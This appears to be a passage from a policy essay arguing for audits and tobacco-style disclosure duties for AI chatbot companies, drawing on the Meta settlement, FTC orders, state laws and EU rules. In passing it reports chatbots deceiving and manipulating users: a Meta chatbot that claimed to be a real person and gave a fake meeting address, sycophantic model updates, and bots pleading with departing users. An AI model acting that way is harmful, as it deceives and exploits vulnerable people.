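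The more important disagreement is whether the auditor will judge if the measures work. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will regularly assess both the implementation and the effectiveness of the new features. The wording Bansal and Hendrix quote refers to implementation. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants obligations to produce measurably better results and someone independent to measure the harm young people experience.

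An auditor can reach different verdicts on the same feature depending on whether they check that it meets a requirement or that it helps users. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a requirement that Meta respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An auditor can check this from timestamps, but Meta could meet the target even if most of its responses were useless form letters.

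The rules on estimating users' ages have a similar weakness. According to the digital rights group EFF (2026), commercial age-checking methods may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16-to-17-year-olds for adults. The agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for minors, so a system that classified everyone as a minor would meet the standard. A chatbot audit could have the same flaw if the auditor counted how often the chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye, but didn't check whether the company had replaced the pleading with subtler pressure.

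Limiting the audit to compliance also affects which design records the auditor can demand. If Meta tested a less noticeable version of the required break reminders, the results would clearly be relevant to whether it was complying with the agreement, but the results of testing a new way to rank posts might not be, even if the new ranking made the feed much harder to leave. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, the feature that keeps adding posts as the user scrolls.

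The exception for privileged material could also keep research on compulsive use from the auditor, if Meta ran that research through its lawyers.

### Whether the agreement covers Meta's chatbots

The agreement covers Facebook and Instagram, so it appears to leave out stand-alone chatbot apps. Its announced terms contain no specific rules for chatbots, but general rules such as the two-hour daily limit might apply to time spent with a chatbot inside Instagram. The block on teenagers' use between midnight and 6 a.m. makes an exception for messaging, according to EFF. If Meta may treat a conversation with a chatbot as messaging, teenagers could still talk to AI characters during those hours.

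New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the national settlement lacks his state's direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. Torrez was already drafting state legislation on chatbots. But New Mexico has no auditor comparable to the one the other states have, and Swift notes that it could not get the kind of compliance terms they negotiated with Meta.

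Meta's chatbots were new when the states filed their federal complaint in October 2023, which helps explain the omission. The Center for Digital Democracy argues that Meta's practices have since changed and that AI now tailors persuasive messages for young people, including in chatbot conversations. An agreement that regulates named features will keep falling behind such changes. A chatbot agreement would stay useful longer if it gave the auditor access to every reward signal and launch decision that affects how much people use the product, whatever the company calls the feature.

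### A private audit or a public archive

In their announcements about Meta, the states mention no public archive like the one that followed the 1998 tobacco settlements. Their case relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, according to the privacy group EPIC, and the settlement ended the trial before they could present all their evidence. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so more of these documents may still become public.

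An auditor inside the company can question the engineers, inspect the current product and ask for a new test, whereas readers of the tobacco archive have only what the companies wrote down. A historian who reads in a blender's handbook that ammonia boosts impact cannot order the company to remake the cigarette without it, but an auditor can ask for a close equivalent, a version of the chatbot with one feature removed.

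A private audit depends on a few people being competent and honest, and outsiders cannot easily check their work. The tobacco archive let critics discover mistakes in earlier readings of the files. If Meta's auditor misreads an experiment and the states' committee doesn't notice, the public summary will repeat the error. A chatbot settlement could combine the two approaches, with an auditor reporting now and a court releasing the underlying design records later.

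### Trade secrets, privacy and capture

Companies have a fair claim to keep some of these records secret. A reward specification may reflect years of expensive experiments, and a rival could use it. Publishing a very effective way to keep people talking might also help less scrupulous companies imitate it. But an auditor can report findings without revealing the formula, for example that the company rewarded its model for return visits and that removing this reward cut pressuring replies by 12 percentage points.

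These secrets also lose their commercial value quickly, because companies replace chatbot models within months. Delaying publication by three years would protect most of what a competitor could use. Someone other than the company should decide which records qualify, since the people who set an embarrassing growth target may mistake it for a trade secret.

Users' privacy is a stronger reason for caution, and it doesn't weaken after three years. EFF objects that the Meta settlement makes the company collect, analyze and keep more information about teenagers, and does not stop attorneys general from seeking that information for their own law enforcement. An auditor who kept copies of people's conversations with a chatbot would create another set of records that police could seek and criminals could steal.

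An auditor can do much of the work without such copies. The launch analysis needs only totals from each experiment. Rescoring and retraining can use test conversations from simulated users or volunteers, and the auditor can run other searches on the company's computers and take away only the counts. But the auditor needs separate totals for heavy users, lonely users and minors, because averages can hide effects on a susceptible minority. Each group must be large enough that nobody can identify its members.

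Capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the company they are supposed to check, is the hardest of these problems to fix by limiting what the auditor publishes. Lawrence warned that the Meta agreement steers regulation towards industry self-regulation, which is notoriously vulnerable to capture. Meta's veto over the choice of auditor could lead to it, because a firm that wants the next such contract has a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Auditors can also be captured because they are grateful for access or rely on the company's engineers, even if everyone acts in good faith.

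The veto has a defensible purpose: without it, Meta might have to open its systems to a competitor's consultant or to someone who had worked for the plaintiffs. A court could address that concern by letting the company strike names with a real conflict of interest, then drawing the auditor by lot from the rest. To keep the company from rewarding a lenient auditor, the court could appoint the auditor for one fixed term and have the company pay the fees through the court. It could also have a second auditor repeat a random tenth of the checks without telling the first auditor which ones, so that the first auditor would have to do every check as if it would be repeated.

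## What disclosure laws and regulators can demand

Meta has to accept an auditor only because the states sued it. A disclosure law can reach records earlier, because it applies to every company in an industry, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. American tobacco law has required such disclosure since 2009. State chatbot laws require much less, although the FTC has asked a few companies for much of what an auditor would want.

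### What tobacco companies must hand over

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA a right to much of what its investigators had struggled to get in 1994. The text in the FDA's *Section 904 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* requires each manufacturer or importer to submit:

- every ingredient it adds to the tobacco, paper or filter, with the quantity in each brand
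- the content, delivery and form of the nicotine in each product
- the amounts of harmful substances in each product and its smoke
- all documents developed after the law took effect that relate to the "health, toxicological, behavioral, or physiologic effects" of current or future products

Companies must by law disclose the form of the nicotine, so they can no longer answer a question about ammonia by quoting the total yield. They must report a new additive, or an increase in an existing one, at least 90 days before making the change. The FDA can also request marketing research and any research on health or behavior that a company supported or possesses. That would include the "special projects" that cigarette makers once funded through an outside council.

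The FDA's *Health Document Submission Requirements for Tobacco Products* includes addiction, emotion, motivation and intentions to use a product among "behavioral" effects. It counts each separately saved draft as a document. It also asks companies to identify authors, recipients and dates, and to provide a glossary of code names. Investigators would have learned from such a glossary that Brown & Williamson's "root technology" meant ammonia.

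The Act also lets the FDA require testing, review new products before companies may sell them, and limit nicotine, though the agency cannot require a level of zero. To pass review, an entirely new product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

### What the tobacco duties have missed

The law requires tobacco companies to submit internal research, but the FDA currently enforces this only for documents from June 23 to December 31, 2009, a period of 192 days. Companies are legally required to preserve all later documents for a future collection, but almost 17 years of research on how tobacco products affect people may still be in their own files.

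The law forbids the FDA to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, though the agency can share them with courts and Congress in some circumstances. The public therefore sees little of what the FDA receives, and has learned far more about cigarette design from the lawsuits of the 1990s than from the 2009 Act.

Review before sale gives companies a stronger reason to submit evidence. The most direct test of whether ammonia speeds up nicotine delivery reached the FDA because manufacturers wanted clearance for their cigarettes. Applicants submit studies that help their case, so the agency still needs the power to ask for the others.

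This review has also been slow. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a huge backlog and routinely missed legal deadlines. In September the FDA (2026) said it might replace the framework, citing a widespread illicit market and the pace of new products. A chatbot company can change its product several times a week, so this kind of review would suit it even less.

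### Where the low-nicotine rule stands

The FDA's proposed limit of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco has stalled and is not in force. The agency announced the idea in 2018, dropped it in 2019, and formally proposed the limit in January 2025, days before the administration changed. The proposal received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025). In September 2025, the government left the rule off its agenda of planned regulations but did not formally withdraw it.

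Cigarette makers argue that a nicotine limit of 0.70 milligrams amounts to the zero level that Congress barred regulators from requiring, and that the limit may be technically unachievable. ITG Brands said compliance would take at least eight to twelve years. Philip Morris's 1978 experiment with low-nicotine tobacco weakens the argument that the limit is unachievable, although supplying a whole country would be harder.

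FDLI's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, by a former director of policy at the FDA's tobacco center, explains why such rules stall. Staff cuts removed the center's rule-writing team, and a final rule needs White House support unless a statute or court sets a deadline. By mid-2025 the FDA had issued only two substantive final rules on tobacco. Both required graphic warnings and had such deadlines, and courts blocked them. If Congress wants chatbot companies to disclose records, it should write the filing dates into the law instead of leaving them to an agency.

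### Which powers reach chatbots

The main laws and orders differ in whom they cover and whether they concern engagement.

| Power | Who must comply | What they must provide | Who receives it | Is engagement covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders, 2025 | Seven named companies | Sworn answers and documents | FTC | Yes, in detail |
| FTC subpoenas, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reportedly, records on safety and privacy | FTC | Unclear |
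| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly reports on crisis referrals and suicide protocols | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Only through break reminders for minors |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | No routine report | The attorney general can investigate | Only through reminders that the companion is not human |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | Risk assessments, yearly audits and research data | Regulators, approved researchers and, in part, the public | Yes, but it reaches few chatbots |
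| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | No routine report under the ban | National authorities can investigate | Only where significant harm is likely |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State authorities and, in part, the public | No |

### The FTC's orders and subpoenas

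In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, using its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer under oath.

The order requires companies to provide any plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. It covers features that increased use as well as those designed to, so a company cannot omit a feature by calling the increase accidental. Companies must explain any link they have drawn between engagement and revenue, including revenue from users' data. Browning (2026) points out in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that longer conversations also give developers more material for improving their models. Companies must also list the safeguards they considered, say why they rejected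 any, and give the job title of whoever approved each version.

The order also demands monthly figures for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of daily minutes of use, broken down by age group. These would show how much more time the heaviest users spend than typical ones. They could also resolve conflicting public estimates of how long people spend on Character.AI.

The order covers the period since January 2022, which includes OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The FTC may therefore already have some evidence of whether return visits influenced the decision to release it. But most items ask for "documents sufficient to show" something, which lets the company choose the documents. An auditor would want the complete list of experiments. The FTC also sent no order to Chai, which had published its methods for increasing engagement, or to the maker of Replika.

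The public may learn only part of what the FTC finds, because the agency reports confidential business information in aggregate or without names. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years. The report was still forthcoming in June 2026, and the FTC's chairman told MLex (2026) that it would inform the agency's enforcement.

The FTC focused on children, but older people can also be vulnerable. In *Scott Gillibrand Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the agency to examine the risks to older people. They cited Thongbue Wongbandue, a stroke survivor. A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. He died after a fall on his way there.

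A separate FTC investigation could lead to penalties. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the investigation began in the summer of 2026, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said it concerned unfair or deceptive practices. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) said the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These reports do not establish that the FTC asked about engagement.

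The FTC could pursue engagement optimization under its existing powers. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. If a chatbot pleads with a user to stay and the user talks for another minute, that probably would not count as substantial injury. A company that found its product worsened sleep among heavy users, and then sent those users more midnight notifications, would be much more exposed to an unfairness claim.

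### State companion laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when the company gets better at noticing distress.

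An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey by a Virginia legislative commission, says many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained substantial changes to the bill. The final law lets injured users sue, and discovery in such a lawsuit could uncover records that the annual report leaves out.

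New York's law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. It does not require routine reports on how the product affects use. A company could comply fully while training its companion to maximize return visits.

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. Many bills follow California's, and common provisions include annual safety reports and limits on manipulative design for minors. JCOTS suggests that several states concentrated on minors because a presidential order discouraging state AI laws exempted child safety. It also warns that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce these laws. Congress had passed no chatbot law by the end of July, and the four federal bills that JCOTS summarizes deal mainly with disclosures to users, age checks and crisis support.

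JCOTS recommends that Virginia require risk assessments, incident reports, usage summaries for users, and a way for users to leave conversations without being manipulated. These measures would help, but a risk assessment contains the company's conclusions, and an auditor also needs the experiments behind them.

### European audits and researcher access

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the kind of audit a chatbot needs. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study these risks, and the rules give A/B test results as an example. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

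The European Commission has used the Act against designs that encourage compulsive use. In 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, because TikTok had launched the rewards in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. TikTok withdrew the program within months. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations made TikTok's main app addictive. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night.

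Most companion apps fall outside these rules. Character.AI has 28 million users worldwide, while the threshold is 45 million in the EU alone. A service that offers private conversations with the company's own model also may not count as an online platform, which the Act defines as a service that spreads users' content to the public. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but rules for search engines might not cover conversations in which someone confides in ChatGPT.

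The United States has no equivalent right of access for researchers, and a bill to create one for social media has repeatedly failed to become law.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

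The ban applies if a technique has either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so investigators may not need a memo stating the company's aim. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay may prolong a single conversation only briefly, so an authority would need evidence of what such messages do over months. The ban does not require companies to file regular reports that would provide this evidence.

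### Frontier AI laws

Laws on the most advanced AI models barely address engagement. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk of a chatbot contributing to 60 separate suicides over a year would not fit this definition.

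New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar model. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors checking a company's plans for catastrophic risks would have little reason to examine its records of retention experiments. The size limits would exclude most companion apps anyway, because SB 53's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

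These laws are still useful as precedents. They require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents by a deadline, and a legislature could extend those requirements to engagement by adding a new category of risk.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator which records to ask for, as Wigand did at Brown & Williamson. But American law generally protects employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and engagement optimization is usually legal. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An engineer who tunes an AI companion's notifications would probably not qualify.

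Other laws protect that engineer only in some cases. California protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, so the engineer would have to connect the notifications to a violation such as consumer deception. Federal securities law protects reports that a company misled its investors. Frances Haugen took this route in 2021, when she gave Facebook's internal research to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This route works less well if the company has told investors exactly what it was doing.

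Confidentiality agreements discourage people from disclosing information even when the law would protect them. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticized the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. A federal law gives employees immunity for confidentially disclosing trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but the immunity does not cover giving a reward specification to a journalist or an academic auditor.

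A disclosure duty would strengthen these protections. If the law required a company to file a list of its experiments, an employee who noticed one missing could report a clear violation without having to show that engagement optimization is illegal.

### A disclosure duty for chatbots

A chatbot law modeled on the tobacco law could require companies to file these records with the FTC and have a senior official certify them under oath.

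| Record | Closest tobacco equivalent | When filed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weights, instructions to raters, system prompts, reply-selection rules and notification settings | Ingredient list | Within 7 days of a release or change |
| Index of every experiment that measured use, with its results and the launch decision | Internal research | Every quarter |
| Research on dependence, regret, loneliness or sleep, including research by contractors | Health and behavioral documents | Within 90 days of completion |
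| Minutes and sessions at the median, 75th, 95th and 99th percentiles, by age group | Nicotine delivery | Every quarter |
| A sealed copy of each widely released model | An old pack of cigarettes | Kept by the company for testing |

Companies should keep all of this for at least ten years after they retire a version, because children who are harmed might not sue until they are adults.

Storing the models would cost little. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 20 versions would need 40 terabytes. At an assumed $5 per terabyte per month, that is $2,400 a year. Stored models could attract thieves, so the company should encrypt them and keep them offline.

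The filing dates differ from tobacco's because requiring 90 days' notice before a change would make chatbots less safe. When OpenAI changed a system prompt overnight to reduce flattery, a waiting period would have kept the worse version in use. If companies filed after the change instead, the FTC would still have learned of the new thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o by early May 2025, and of the A/B results soon after the end of June.

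A demand for every relevant document, including drafts, can produce more than an agency can read, which may be why the tobacco duty failed. An index also avoids this problem, because FTC staff could search a list of experiments for those that raised use and worsened well-being, then request full files only for those.

The FTC should publish the usage figures each year and release the older technical records after a delay, as the tobacco settlements did with internal documents. It should also test the public summaries on ordinary readers. The tobacco law requires such research for its list of harmful substances, which is sensible given how "light" cigarettes misled smokers.

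### Would companies stop writing things down?

A filing duty would give AI companies a reason to avoid candid memos, and some would write less, just as cigarette makers moved sensitive research to outside bodies.

The duty therefore relies mainly on records that companies need to run their products. Engineers cannot train a model without specifying the reward, or compare two versions without recording which users received which. A company could delete these records, but gaps in a numbered index would be easier to spot than the absence of a memo that was never written. The duty should also cover at least the factual results of research by contractors and law firms, since privilege protects legal advice much better than it protects measurements.

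A more serious danger is that companies would stop measuring harm. If a company tracks return visits but never asks users about regret, its filings will show no sign of harm. The law could require companies that run an experiment on use with more than, say, 100,000 participants to ask a random sample of them whether they were glad of the time they spent. A short survey would not detect every harm, but it would make it harder for a company to remain ignorant of the harm its product causes.

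Legislators could also protect honest risk reviews. American courts already exclude evidence that a company made repairs after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could stop a plaintiff from using a prompt, accurate risk review as proof of fault, but only if the company acted on the warning. Investigators would still need testimony to learn about decisions that executives make in conversation and never write down.

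### The cost to small companies

The FDA estimates that its health-document filing takes an average of 50 hours, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Public Citizen's figures of 337 companion apps and $120 million in projected revenue imply an average of about $356,000 per app, so one filing would cost 1.4 percent of the average app's annual revenue. Quarterly filings could cost several times as much, and most apps earn far less than the average.

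Exemptions should not be based on revenue alone, because a small company can have many attached users. Chai had about 4 million users. The full duty could start at 1 million monthly users, while companies below that threshold would keep the same records and file them only on request. If an app runs on another company's model, the model's developer could file the training records, and the app's company could report its own prompts, selection rules and notifications.

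JCOTS proposes exempting chatbots whose design limits the risk, for example because they cannot remember earlier conversations or talk for more than three hours continuously. A small tutoring app could then easily avoid the paperwork. The three-hour limit alone seems too generous, since someone could talk to a companion chatbot for two hours every night and never reach it.

### The free speech objection

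The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first graphic cigarette warnings on this ground in 2012. (The second set is on hold for a different reason. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that an appeals court thought the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by adding warnings.)

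Two rulings from 2024 are closer to the chatbot proposal. A federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It also found that the state probably could not make online businesses write assessments of whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Both requirements would have made companies express opinions on contested subjects.

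The proposed duty covers facts and existing records, such as the weight on a reward, the result of a test and the number of minutes people spent using the product. The Supreme Court has given governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about what a business sells. Companies also routinely file financial accounts and drug trial results, and courts don't treat every filing as a political statement. But a chatbot company could argue that its reward settings are editorial choices about what its product should say, and no court has settled that question.

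Legislators can reduce the risk by not requiring companies to judge whether their product is "addictive" or "manipulative". They should also make each duty legally separate, so that a court can reject the mandatory survey question and leave the test index in force.

Laws that require publication can also conflict with companies' property rights in their trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public, ruling that it took their trade secrets without compensation. For chatbots, delaying publication and having trade secret claims independently reviewed would reduce this risk. If a court still blocked publication, the FTC could keep the records confidential and use them in its own investigations.
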